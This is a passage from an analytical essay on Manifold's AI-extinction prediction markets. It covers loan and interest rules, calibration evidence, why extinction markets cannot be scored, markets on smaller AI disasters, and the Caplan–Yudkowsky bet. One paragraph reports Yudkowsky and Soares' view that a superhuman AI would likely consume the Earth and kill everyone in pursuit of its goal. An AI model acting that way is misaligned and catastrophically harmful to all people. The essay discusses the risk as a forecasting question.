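All this arithmetic assumes Manifold will lend back the entire stake. According to the April 2026 copy of its FAQ, Manifold lends at most 5% of a trader's equity on any one market, where equity is the value of the trader's shares minus what they already owe.

A sceptic who puts 5% of their equity into NO can still get all of it back. One who puts in half gets back only a tenth of the stake and waits for the rest. For a sceptic who wants 5% a year, the lowest YES price at which NO is worth buying then looks like this:

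| NO stake as a share of equity | Part of the stake that loans can return | 2030 market | 2100 market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | All | 1.6% | 34% |
| 10% | Half | 8% | 95% |
| 50% | One tenth | 13% | 97% |

The cap restricts sceptics more than pessimists because NO shares cost much more than YES shares. Filling a limit order for Ṁ10,000 of YES at 14% takes about Ṁ61,400 of NO. To borrow back the full stake, the YES buyer needs Ṁ200,000 of equity, while a lone sceptic needs about Ṁ1.2 million. About 120 sceptics with Ṁ10,000 of equity each could do the same, if all of them were willing to bet. Loans therefore help a crowd of small sceptics correct an extinction price, but are much less useful to a single rich one. The cap also stops a rich pessimist from borrowing back most of a very large YES position.

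Manifold also caps total borrowing, at 100% of equity for users without a subscription. A trader who borrows the maximum on twenty markets reaches this cap. From then on, mana borrowed against a 2100 bet takes up room, for life, that the trader could have used for something else. In the comments on Manifold's January announcement, a user called Irigi explained that when only the per-market cap existed, traders who kept their bets small didn't have to think about how long a market would run. With a total cap, traders do better to save their borrowing for short markets, where profits arrive sooner. This largely defeats the original purpose of the loans.

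Subscribers at the higher membership levels can borrow up to two or three times their equity, but only free loans make sense for an extinction bet. Someone who borrowed Ṁ0.86 on margin to buy a NO share in the 2030 market would owe about Ṁ0.35 in interest by the deadline, which is more than the Ṁ0.14 they would gain on the share.

Many of the smaller AI markets don't qualify for any loan. A market needs more than ten traders to qualify, and the one on a rogue AI causing a million deaths has had eight. A market must also be "ranked", meaning its profits count towards the site's leagues. Dillard's market has enough traders, but it isn't known whether it is ranked.

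### Interest payments instead of loans

Shortly before Manifold tried paying interest, a trader called Brad argued for the idea in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*. Brad objected that loans only change when payments happen. However fast the loans are, a fair bet remains slightly unattractive to a trader who prefers mana now to mana later, because the trader pays the stake before getting it back. Interest gives the trader extra mana, so at the right rate it can fully make up for the wait.

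Brad illustrates this with a Ṁ100 bet on a coin flip that pays out in a week. If mana loses 1% of its value to the bettor each day, the bet is worth −Ṁ6.8 without loans, −Ṁ6.6 with a 1% daily loan, and −Ṁ0.07 if Manifold pays 1% a day in interest.

The general point is right, but the example makes loans look worse than they are, because after a week they have returned only 7% of the stake. On a fair bet of Ṁ100 that pays out in 2030, a trader who wants a 5% annual return loses Ṁ14.4 by waiting without loans and about Ṁ1.35 with them. Loans remove around nine tenths of the loss that worries Brad, as long as the caps don't limit them.

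Daniel replied the next day in *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), which uses "margin loans" to mean the free daily loans. Daniel agreed that interest was the better way to compensate for the time value of money but thought it didn't address good traders' main problem, which is that they could be winning other bets with the same mana. Paying everybody 5% doesn't make a slow bet better relative to a fast one. A loan frees the mana after about 100 days whether the question resolves in one year or fifty, so the trader can make both bets.

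Daniel's argument is convincing for the 2030 market. The table of thresholds shows that even a trader who expects 15% a year should buy NO at anything above 6%, as long as the stake is small enough for the loan to return all of it. The argument doesn't work for 2100, because such a trader has no use for a profit that far away, and 5% interest wouldn't persuade them either.

Ziddletwix, a trader with around Ṁ2 million to spare, disagreed with Brad on a more basic point. Ziddletwix saw loans as a way to keep users from running out of mana and quitting, and thought hardly anyone notices small differences in expected profit. In Ziddletwix's view, people avoid distant questions mainly because they get no feedback and don't know whether Manifold will still exist, and interest would require the site to issue a great deal of new mana without fixing this. Ziddletwix expected to collect about Ṁ100,000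 a year in interest by parking spare mana in a safe market, and another user planned to create a market called "resolves YES" for this purpose.

Ziddletwix was right about the abuse. Manifold dropped interest soon afterwards and gave the abuse as a reason. The point about feedback applies most strongly to extinction, since a sceptic who buys NO in the 2100 market will probably never find out that they won.

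How the site pays interest matters a lot in an extinction market. Manifold paid it in shares, so a NO holder who survived to the deadline would collect on the extra shares, while a YES holder would have more shares that never pay. If the interest compounded at 5%, it would exactly offset the wait for a sceptic who requires a 5% return, and that sceptic would buy NO in both markets whenever the market's probability of extinction was above zero. If it didn't compound, the probability would have to be above about 1% for 2030 and 88% for 2100. Users argued over whether Manifold's interest compounded, and the company withdrew the payments before the answer mattered.

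Brad wanted Manifold to pay daily interest, in new mana, on the value of each position. Unlike Manifold's loans, which leave a YES holder with a debt, the interest would be income that YES holders received while they were alive. At 5% a year, if the price stayed at Ṁ0.14, the payments on a YES share until 2100 would be worth almost Ṁ0.14 today. Traders could then hold YES purely for the income, and the price could stay up even if nobody thought extinction was that likely.

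### Whether the rule changes moved the prices

No published series of prices or trading volumes for an extinction market spans either the 2024 abolition of loans or the changes of January 2026. Only a handful of prices exist, from well before and well after.

Around September 2023, a Manifold market put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 30%. In *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), an adviser to a rival play-money site says the cost of locking up capital for years distorted this price.

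But Manifold was lending traders their stakes back at the time. At the old FAQ's loan rate of 2% a day, a sceptic who wanted a return of 5% a year should have bought NO whenever the market price was above about 1%, and one who wanted 15% should have bought it above 5%. The earlier 28% threshold for June 2023 applies only to a trader who couldn't borrow. Loan caps may have stopped the richest sceptics from getting their mana back, though it isn't clear what caps Manifold had then. For everybody else, locked capital is a poor explanation of a price of 25% or 30%. Either too few sceptics were paying attention, or traders don't respond to these incentives as the formulas assume.

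Ending loans should have pushed extinction prices up. A loan is worth the same amount per mana on either side, but at a price of 25% a NO share costs three times as much mana as a YES share, so NO buyers lost more when the loans ended. In May 2024, the lowest price at which someone who put the risk at 5% would buy NO in the 2030 market jumped from about 1% to about 25%. But by early 2025 Randall's market had fallen to 5%, and the 2100 price had roughly halved.

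This is the opposite of what the cost of waiting predicts. It doesn't prove that loans have no effect, because too much else changed in the same months. In the announcement reproduced in *Manifold exploring real cash prizes*, the company also ended transfers of mana between users, stopped adding mana to a market's pool as traders joined, and raised the cost of creating markets. The tenfold fall in mana's dollar value took effect at the same time. Users rushed to donate their mana before the fall, and some may have sold extinction shares to get mana to donate.

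Manifold made special loans during that rush. According to a comment on *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, one trader borrowed the full value of their investments to give to charity, promised not to sell large positions before May, and had to repay by 2 January 2025. The next recorded extinction prices are from close to that deadline, when any of these borrowers who held a lot of YES may have had to sell it.

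January 2026 is even less useful as a test. Free loans disappeared only briefly, and Manifold was changing the caps, the interest and the subscriptions almost from one day to the next. The 2100 price rose by a point or two between early 2025 and June 2026, but there are no prices from in between to show when. The cut in the daily rate from 1.5% to 1% gave a 5% sceptic no reason to trade, because that person wouldn't have bought NO at these prices under either rate.

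For one AI market, copies do exist from before and after the changes. Manifold's page on a rogue AI causing a million deaths showed the same number of traders, volume and prices in June 2025 and February 2026. Nobody had traded on it in between, and it had too few traders to qualify for loans under the rules in the April FAQ anyway.

The best evidence that the rules affect long-term betting comes from individual traders. AnonUser, who bets mostly on American politics and had borrowed more than their entire net worth, used to invest whenever a market looked mispriced by at least 1.8%. When the free loans stopped, AnonUser raised this threshold to 4% and began selling old positions. Later, with loans restored but the total cap in force, AnonUser complained of having no mana left to take a return of more than 5% on a three-year market. Another user, Velaris, responded to the subscription requirement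 by announcing that they would stop trading long-term. If sceptics on the extinction markets behave like this, tighter loans leave high prices uncorrected.

When a user asked for evidence that Manifold's long-term markets had been inaccurate before the January changes, the developer who posts as SG replied that "things can always be better!" and offered no figures. SG also wanted to make the site more fun and thought it had become a little stale. Users can download Manifold's record of individual trades, so anyone could compare purchases of NO in the extinction markets before and after 30 April 2024 with those in markets about to resolve, where loans hardly matter. If loans had been helping sceptics, NO purchases should have dropped much more in the extinction markets than in the others.

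## Manifold's accuracy on resolved questions and whether it carries over

Manifold has resolved many thousands of yes/no questions, and on most of them its prices were reasonable estimates. That accuracy may not carry over to the extinction markets, because the record comes from questions that have ended, usually within months, and that paid out to whichever side was right.

### How to score a market

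A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a price was right. If an event priced at 14% doesn't happen, the price may have been accurate or far too high. Calibration studies therefore group many markets with similar prices and count how many resolve YES.

In an invented example, 200 markets are priced between 10% and 20%, with an average of 14%. If the prices were perfectly calibrated, we would expect 28 markets to resolve YES. If 24 do, the observed frequency is 12% and the error is two percentage points. Chance alone could explain that error, since the standard error for 200 independent markets is about 2.5 points. Repeating the count for every price range gives a calibration curve.

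A calibration check must compare how often a group of markets resolves YES with the group's average price, not the midpoint of its price range. A reader raised this objection to *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis of 7,661 resolved markets. If most markets between 0% and 10% trade at 1%, comparing their outcomes with 5% creates a false calibration error. The mistake matters most for prices near 0% or 100%, where several of the extinction markets trade.

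Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In the example, traders could have put all 200 markets at exactly 14% without any idea which 24 would resolve YES. The Brier score penalises this kind of ignorance as well as bad calibration. It is the average squared gap between the price *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for YES and 0 for NO:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

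Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The 200 markets would score 0.106, the same (to three decimals) as a forecaster who knew only that 12% of them would resolve YES and gave each one a 12% chance.

### Manifold's record

In March 2025 Manifold told visitors that its forecasts were "on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability". The claim was in the site's standard introduction, which appeared underneath the small market on AI killing more than 5% of humans. The figure is presumably the average gap, across groups of markets, between prices and how often the predicted events happened, since nobody can observe the true probability of a single event.

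Manifold's *Calibration*, in a copy from January 2026, describes how the site measures its accuracy. Every hour, Manifold samples 2% of all past trades on resolved yes/no questions with at least 15 traders, which came to 90,000 trades at the time. It averages the prices before and after each trade, groups similar averages, and checks how often the markets in each group resolved YES. The Brier score was 0.174 in the January copy and 0.173 in a copy from March. A heavily traded question counts many times in this sample. Manifold warns that the method may make the site look less accurate than it is, because a large mistaken trade counts even if someone corrects it immediately.

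Vincent Luczkow, a Manifold user, tried a different method in October 2022, taking one price from each yes/no market at the midpoint of its life. According to *Predicting the future with the power of the internet*, the results lay almost perfectly on the line for perfect calibration. Another user, wasabipesto, built the site Calibration City to compare Manifold with Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket, and also concluded that prediction markets are pretty well calibrated.

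Manifold's measured accuracy depends on which price is used for each market. Commenters on *Look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city* noticed that Manifold looked underconfident when the chart used each market's average price over its whole life, but almost perfectly calibrated when it used the price at the midpoint. If a hundred markets open at 50% and climb steadily to 100% as evidence comes in, their average price is 75%, but all of them resolve YES. A chart of averages would make them look underconfident even if every price was right when traders set it.

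*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 post, reports a less flattering result. Its author had the AI model Opus 5 download Manifold's resolved yes/no markets, and excluded the roughly one third that lasted under a week or had fewer than three traders. Prices in the remaining markets were too high by about 8 percentage points three days after opening, 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point three days before resolution. About 36% of the markets resolved YES.

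Some of this bias probably comes from an unusual group of 6,082 markets in the sample, on New Year's resolutions for 2024. Only 16% of them resolved YES, and their early prices were more misleading than informative.

A commenter then found a more serious problem. Nobody knows in advance when a market will resolve or how many traders it will attract, so selecting markets on those facts uses information from the future. Using the price at a market's midpoint has the same flaw. If someone asks in 2023 whether an event will happen before 2030, and it happens after six months, the midpoint is three months in. If it never happens, the midpoint is in 2026. A person looking at the price in 2023 can't know which midpoint applies. The author agreed and withdrew the post to redo the analysis, but discovered that Manifold overwrites a market's planned closing date when it resolves early. The figures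 are still the most detailed breakdown of Manifold's accuracy, but should be read with some caution. Luczkow's midpoints presumably have the same problem.

### Long markets, busy markets and AI markets

To compare groups with different shares of YES outcomes, the 2026 post uses a skill score, where *b* is the share of the group that resolved YES:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{b(1-b)}$$

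A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and one who always quotes *b* gets 0. Markets that took about a year to resolve had a score near 0 three days after opening. Shortly before resolution, long-running markets scored higher than short ones, perhaps because the answer was nearly settled by then.

In January 2026, a user asked Manifold for this kind of evidence. SG replied that things can always be better, but gave no figures.

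In Manifold's own data, calibration improves with more traders only until a market has somewhere between 10 and 20. In the 2026 post, accuracy improved with trading volume up to about Ṁ10,000, mostly over the first Ṁ1,000, and then levelled off or got worse. On Accrue's figures, Dillard's extinction market is far above both levels. One commenter suggested that the busiest markets are the most fun ones, which may also be the hardest to predict.

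In 2023, traders bet on whether a claimed room-temperature superconductor was real. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) observes that Manifold's founders and several of its best traders bet NO, with nobody comparable on the other side, but the price still went much too high. Prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, which use real money, also went too high, reaching the 40s and 50s, so play money wasn't to blame. There weren't enough well-informed traders to outweigh the people who wanted to bet on something exciting.

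Skill also varies a lot by subject:

| Manifold topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill after 3 days | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 433 | 55% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| AI (all) | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI impacts | 393 | 31% | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
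| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| New Year's resolutions, 2024 | 6,082 | 16% | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

Traders showed some skill on AI safety questions, but early on it was less than half their skill on American politics. The author guesses that actuarial tables, which don't exist for human extinction, give traders a very good starting point on the questions in the top row.

### Comparisons with real money

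If play money made people careless, Manifold should be clearly less accurate than the real-money exchanges, but the evidence is mixed. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* gives Polymarket a Brier score of 0.025, against Manifold's 0.17, but the questions and the timing of the prices differ. An exchange full of questions with nearly certain answers will score very well without any special insight. The same problem affects comparisons with Metaculus' self-reported 0.111, which a critic of Manifold cited in 2024.

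A fair test of Manifold against Polymarket needs both sites to forecast the same events. An undergraduate planned to compare their prices a week before resolution on at least 150 matched questions, and opened a Manifold market called "Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?" A copy of the page from September 2025 shows that market at 55%. In an early plot of about a hundred pairs, most of the prices were close together, but on a few neglected questions Manifold's price stayed wrong for weeks while Polymarket's moved. One of these questions asked how many SpaceX Starship launches would reach space in 2024.

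Play money can evidently work. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money market of its own, reports that it is essentially level with Polymarket and Kalshi on both calibration and Brier score. (The company has an obvious interest in that result.)

Election results get a lot of attention in these arguments, but one election is weak evidence. Before the 2024 US presidential vote, Manifold and Metaculus put the race at about 50%, while Polymarket favoured Donald Trump, who won. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* starts from 90% confidence that Metaculus had the better estimate and concludes that the result should lower this only to 88%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if Polymarket had Trump at 60%:

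$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.88$$

### Why extinction markets are missing from the record

Every study above uses only resolved markets. The statistics can never include a human extinction market that correctly resolved YES, because nobody would be left to calculate them. Even if traders priced a long series of extinction questions correctly, anyone still alive to check would find that all of them had resolved NO and conclude that the prices had been too high.

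A NO resolution can enter Manifold's record, but it would be weak evidence of whether the price was accurate. Suppose that at the start of 2025 somebody thought Randall's 5% and a price of 14% were equally likely to be the true chance of extinction before 2030. Humanity's survival would raise the probability they should give to the 5% figure from 50% to only about 52%. The Brier score doesn't help either. When a market resolves NO, any price up to 41% scores better than Manifold's average of 0.17, so a market that had put extinction at 40% would improve the site's average.

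The 2100 market can't add even a NO resolution to Manifold's record for another 73 years. Manifold is only five years old, so it has never resolved a question that ran for longer than that. Dillard's market is roughly 5% of the way through its life, equivalent to day three of a two-month market. The 2026 post found Manifold's prices least reliable at that stage.

Unresolved questions also distort the measured accuracy of ordinary long-term markets. In another invented example, users ask at the start of 2023 whether each of a hundred events will happen before 2030, and three of the events happen each year. By the end of 2026, twelve markets have resolved YES and the other 88 are still open. A study of resolved markets would find that every event happened, although only 21 of the hundred will happen before 2030. Until the NO resolutions arrive, overpriced long-term questions can look accurately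 priced or even underpriced.

Even a large and complete sample might not show how accurate the extinction markets are. Suppose 150 of the 200 markets in the first example were ordinary questions, 50 were about distant catastrophes, and all 24 YES outcomes came from the ordinary ones. Prices across the whole group would still be only two points off, even though every catastrophe price was far too high.

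*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that on the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, the relation between prices and outcomes varied with the subject, the time left and the size of the trades. Prices on politics were too close to 50%, and on Kalshi this bias was greater for large trades. A simple model of these factors explained 87% of the variation in this relation between groups of Kalshi markets, or 72% for groups left out when fitting it. If a price on an election a few months away needs adjusting for its subject and horizon, there is no reason to read a price on extinction in 2100 without adjustment, but there are no resolved markets from which to calculate one.

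### Small probabilities and distant dates

Calibration is especially weak evidence that a low price on a distant event is accurate. Because traders must wait for a payout, low prices stay too high and, as *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* points out, high prices stay too low. Its example is the 3% chance that traders gave to Jesus returning in 2026, when a NO share bought at 97 cents would earn only about 3.1% over the year.

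An error of three points is smaller than the four-point average error that Manifold advertises, but if the real chance was one in 100,000, a price of 3% was 3,000 times too high. For extinction, the difference between 1% and 5% is enormous, yet it would count as a modest error on a calibration chart. Even if every market were accurate to within four points, which an average doesn't guarantee, Randall's 5% would be compatible with anything from 1% to 9%.

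Other causes besides impatience also keep the prices of long shots too high. Gamblers have long overpaid for unlikely outcomes, and this favourite–longshot bias shows up on Kalshi too. By 2024 Manifold had also stopped users from betting below 1% or above 99%, so traders who thought an event had a one in a thousand chance could not push the price that low. However, *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* found that low-priced contracts there were well calibrated. But calibration on Polymarket improved as resolution approached, and betting against a long shot that expires next week ties up money only briefly.

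This distortion makes some of Manifold's successes hard to judge. The company's calibration page mentions a market that gave a 5–10% chance of a felony conviction for Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a month before there was any news of fraud. That price may have reflected foresight, but an unlikely and distant event can also be priced at 5–10% when traders know nothing about it. To tell the difference, one would need to check how Manifold priced convictions of other executives who turned out to be honest.

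Subtracting the average bias can't correct the extinction prices. Taking 8 points off Dillard's 14% gives a plausible-looking 6%, but taking the midpoint bias of 6 points off Randall's 5% gives less than zero. The average covers markets at every price, so it doesn't show how large the error is at low prices.

### The case for trusting the same traders

The best argument that Manifold's record carries over to extinction markets is that the same people trade on them. Many have spent years making forecasts in public, and some care about accuracy more than mana. In the January 2026 discussion, a user, Irigi, described mana as a way of tracking how well they predict, and said the loan rules mattered for their effect on accuracy. Traders like this may still aim for accuracy on a question that can't pay them. They also know the subject, since Manifold's midpoint prices on AI questions were much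 better than guessing.

That argument gives some reason to take the traders' opinions seriously, especially in the 2030 market, where sceptics can still expect to collect their winnings and see their forecast scored. It gives less reason to trust the price. Manifold argues on its calibration page that prediction markets must be at least as accurate as experts, because otherwise experts could make a lot of money correcting them. An expert who thinks the extinction price is too low has no such opportunity. Correction is slow even when it is profitable, since traders undid less than half of Rasooly and Rozzi's arbitrary price changes in two months.

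Traders' reputations don't carry over well either. The AI questions that earned these traders their reputations were mostly about things like when a company would release a model or how it would score on a test. Skill at these questions helps traders judge how soon a dangerous system might exist, but none of the questions required them to predict whether such a system would kill everybody.

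## Questions and bets on AI disaster that a pessimist could collect on

A pessimist who is right about extinction can never collect on an extinction market, but can bet on the danger in other ways. A market can be about a disaster that most people would survive, or about what experts will later think the risk was. Two people can also bet privately, with the optimist paying first. Manifold's users have tried both kinds of market, mostly on a very small scale, and a few people have made private bets for real money.

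### Smaller disasters

Scrooge McDuck, the user who compared extinction markets to opinion polls, opened a series of markets on how many people a single AI disaster will kill. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* lists prices for eight thresholds as of 15 April 2025. The AI must be the main cause and must have done something most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. Deaths don't count if the AI was correctly following orders from someone authorised to give them.

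| Deaths before 2040 | Price | Price as a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% | – |
| At least 1,000 | 60% | 77% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% | 60% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% | 81% |
| At least 1 million | 25% | 86% |
| At least 10 million | 18% | 72% |
| At least 100 million | 16% | 89% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% | 44% |

McDuck expects AI disasters to follow a power law, as plagues and wars roughly do. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in deaths *N* cuts the probability by the same factor:

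$$\Pr(\text{at least } N \text{ deaths}) = C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

A line through the top and bottom prices in the table gives an α of about 0.15, so each extra zero in the death toll lowers the probability by around 29%. Extending the line to a world population of 8.2 billion gives about a 5% chance that AI kills everyone before 2040.

That looks reasonable next to the extinction prices, but it depends on very little trading. The market on 10 million deaths had nine traders and a volume of Ṁ262. Survivors in remote places would also be much harder to kill than everyone else, so the real curve probably bends down at the end. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected estimates for other proposed causes of human extinction, including a power law for deaths from biological weapons. The estimates ranged from zero to 0.056%. If AI resembles those threats, 5% is far too high, but whether it does is the main point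 in dispute.

McDuck's prices also conflict with an earlier series that used the same standard of AI misbehaviour. Around the start of 2025, according to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, traders in the earlier series put the chance of at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 at 56%. A few months later, traders in McDuck's market put the chance of that many deaths before 2040 at 36%, despite the eleven extra years. At those prices, a NO share in the 2029 market and a YES share in the 2040 market would together cost Ṁ0.80 and always pay at least Ṁ1.

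The earlier price may have fallen before April. If it hadn't, traders left a twenty-point gap between two markets where the winners could collect. The pools were presumably so small that closing the gap would have earned only a few mana. This weakens the case that bad incentives caused the eleven-point gap between AI extinction and extinction from any cause in 2023, because neglect can evidently produce a larger gap.

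A user called Yaqubali asked when a rogue AI will first cause a million deaths. The February 2026 copy, with eight traders, divides the probability between periods, and the prices add up to 15% by 2040, 36% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Separate markets with the same rules had roughly similar prices, though each had only three traders. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths before 2040?* stood at 10%, and the version for 2045 stood at 24%, compared with 22% by 2045 in the combined market. In the combined market, the last quarter of the century has a probability of 31%, but the quarter before it has only 11%. This difference is hard to explain and, with so few traders, may be noise.

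A question's wording can affect its odds as much as the size of the disaster does. In February 2026 Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths*, which had six traders and a deadline at the end of 2035, stood at 73%. McDuck's older market on 1,000 deaths was at 60%, even though it had four more years to run. The newer market also counts military AI, and its creator agreed to include deaths that a fleet of self-driving cars causes over many years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers.

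More people trade when the disaster is small and the deadline is close. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* had 71 traders in October 2025. Each death counts as $10 million in losses, so an incident that killed 100 people would qualify. Traders gave a 71% chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2030.

Experts seem to expect serious incidents later. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave 70%. Both groups thought that if it happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. For the experts, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The Manifold question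 requires only a hundredth of the financial damage, which a single cyberattack might cause, and this could explain much of the difference.

These markets can at least build up a record. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is about an incident in 2026 that does more than $100 million in damage. In May it had 26 traders and stood at 25%, and it closes on 31 December. Nobody will learn much from one result, but the results of a few dozen such questions would show whether Manifold's users tend to overestimate AI disasters.

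### Yudkowsky's objection

Harrison Lucas's small market on whether AI would kill more than 5% of humans before 2030 stood at 5% in March 2025. Yudkowsky objected that an AI that kills half a billion people will usually kill everyone, so the market misses most of the danger.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the reasoning on the website for their book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?", they write that the most likely outcome is an AI that consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal. Such an AI would have no reason to stop at half a billion deaths, and one too weak to defeat humanity would probably never kill that many people.

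If Yudkowsky is right, a low price on a partial disaster is compatible with a high risk of extinction. Consider two traders who care only about outcomes in which they can collect:

| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills over 5% of humans but not everyone | 5% | 3.5% |
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 0% | 31% |
| Chance that the market's event happens | 5% | 34.5% |
| Most they would pay for a YES share | Ṁ0.05 | Ṁ0.05 |

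Trader B divides 3.5% by the 69% chance that humanity survives, which gives 5%. The two traders disagree completely about AI, but their disagreement doesn't show in the market price.

The problem also affects smaller disasters. Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* covers events that kill 100,000 people or displace more than 10 million within a year. In December 2025 it had 96 traders, who gave AI 13% and a pandemic 63%. One commenter suspected that the odds for AI and nuclear war were too low, because if either killed 100,000 people, it might well kill billions, including anyone who had bet on it.

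Another user asked Yudkowsky what would make AI go suddenly from killing nobody to killing everybody. McDuck is also sceptical of this jump, and thinks the arguments for it are too speculative to justify expecting AI to depart from the pattern of other disasters. If AI systems first become capable of serious harm while people can still stop them, we should see some medium-sized disasters before an enormous one. How often those happened, and how well people contained them, would be evidence about the larger risk.

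A run of worsening accidents would worry almost everybody, but a quiet decade would reassure McDuck more than Yudkowsky, who doesn't expect many warnings. Even accidents would be ambiguous evidence, since some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected them to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

Metaculus forecasters are divided on whether an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity would go on to kill most people. In early 2025, their median probability was 50%, and the middle half of individual answers ranged from 15% to 87.5%.

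Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable…* is an attempt to bet on the disagreement directly. Traders bet on whether more than a year will pass between AI's hundredth victim and an event that kills a billion people. In April 2026, it stood at 87% with five traders. Rob Bensinger pointed out in the comments that it can resolve only after AI has killed a billion people, and few would expect Manifold to exist by then. He suggested asking whether AI will directly kill 100 people in one dramatic disaster before it can do every major kind of scientific work in at least one hard science. That question could pay either side, and it would test whether there is a warning before AI becomes extremely capable.

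Neither McDuck's rules nor Lucas's settle whether a pandemic would count if somebody created it with the help of an AI that wasn't superhuman. Yudkowsky thought this was the most likely partial disaster and asked whether it would count in Lucas's market. Jonathan Ray asked McDuck much the same question, and McDuck hadn't decided.

### Asking the experts in 2100

Isaac King's Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* is a bet on expert opinion rather than on a disaster. King promises a poll in 2100 of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals, superintelligences and anyone else who could reasonably be called an expert. They will be asked what probability people should have given in 2023 to superhuman AI causing human extinction or something worse before 2075. In September 2025 the market stood at 38% with 17 traders.

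YES holders can collect here, because the experts could decide that humanity faced a 60% risk and survived by luck. But the poll takes place only if humanity survives, so the price can be lower than traders' own estimates of the risk. Suppose a trader thinks the right answer is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, for an average of 50%, and that the experts will work out which. Out of 100 possible futures, humanity survives in 45 of the 50 with low risk and 5 of the 50 with high risk. The experts will therefore answer 10% in 45 of the 50 futures where the poll takes place and 90% in the other 5, for an average of 18%. If the market pays according to their answer, a YES share is worth only Ṁ0.18 to this trader.

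In general, if a trader's estimates of the risk have mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the share is worth

$$c = \mu - \frac{\sigma^{2}}{1-\mu}$$

Only a trader who is sure of the answer should pay the full mean. Taken literally, then, a price of 38% would mean that traders put the risk at 38% or more, well above Dillard's 14%, even though King's question has an earlier deadline. (It also includes fates worse than extinction, but these would have to be very likely to explain the gap.)

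Commenter Camille Perrin raised the further problem that hindsight bias would be enormous. People who have lived safely with AI for decades may struggle to believe the danger was ever serious. Perrin added that if superhuman AI always kills everyone, the poll can happen only in a world that never built it, so no superintelligence will be around to correct the humans. Another commenter replied that people have managed to estimate the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without being badly misled by having survived it. If Perrin is right, the experts' answers will be too low, and a well-informed trader would pay even less for YES.

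The most likely reason the price is as high as 38% is that hardly anyone has tried to correct it. Total trading volume was Ṁ388, which would cost 39 cents at Manifold's 2024 rate, and traders on both sides have to wait until 2100 to be paid.

Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* has a much shorter time frame. It resolves based on whether the median respondent in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI gives an extremely bad long-run outcome a probability above 5%. It had 49 traders and stood at 69% in May 2026. It should resolve soon after the survey comes out, but it only forecasts what experts think, not how dangerous AI is.

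### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the full terms, published in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, so survivors in a mine shaft wouldn't be enough. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control, but not if they build one and release it. Either side's heirs can inherit the bet.

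The pessimist gets to spend the money while there is still time, and the optimist collects in the only future where money is any use. To find the implied probability, let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world, *T* the 13 years until settlement and *r* the yearly return, after inflation, that the money could earn elsewhere. The bet is fair when the $100 equals the present value of the expected repayment:

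$$100 = (1-p)\,\frac{200}{(1+r)^{T}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{T}}{2}$$

With no interest, *p* is 50%. At a return of 2%, $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030. Only the remaining $71 of the $200 is a penalty for being wrong, so *p* falls to about 35%.

Caplan also has to consider whether Yudkowsky will pay. If Yudkowsky defaults with probability *d*, the 2 in the formula becomes 2(1 − *d*).

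| Yearly return after inflation | Implied probability if repayment is certain | With a 20% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 38% |
| 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 4% | 17% | Below zero |
| 5.5% | 0% | Below zero |

Caplan should take the bet only if the chance of doom is below the figure in the table, and Yudkowsky, who needn't worry about default, should take it only if the chance is above the figure in the middle column. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 without any bet. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from an ordinary loan.

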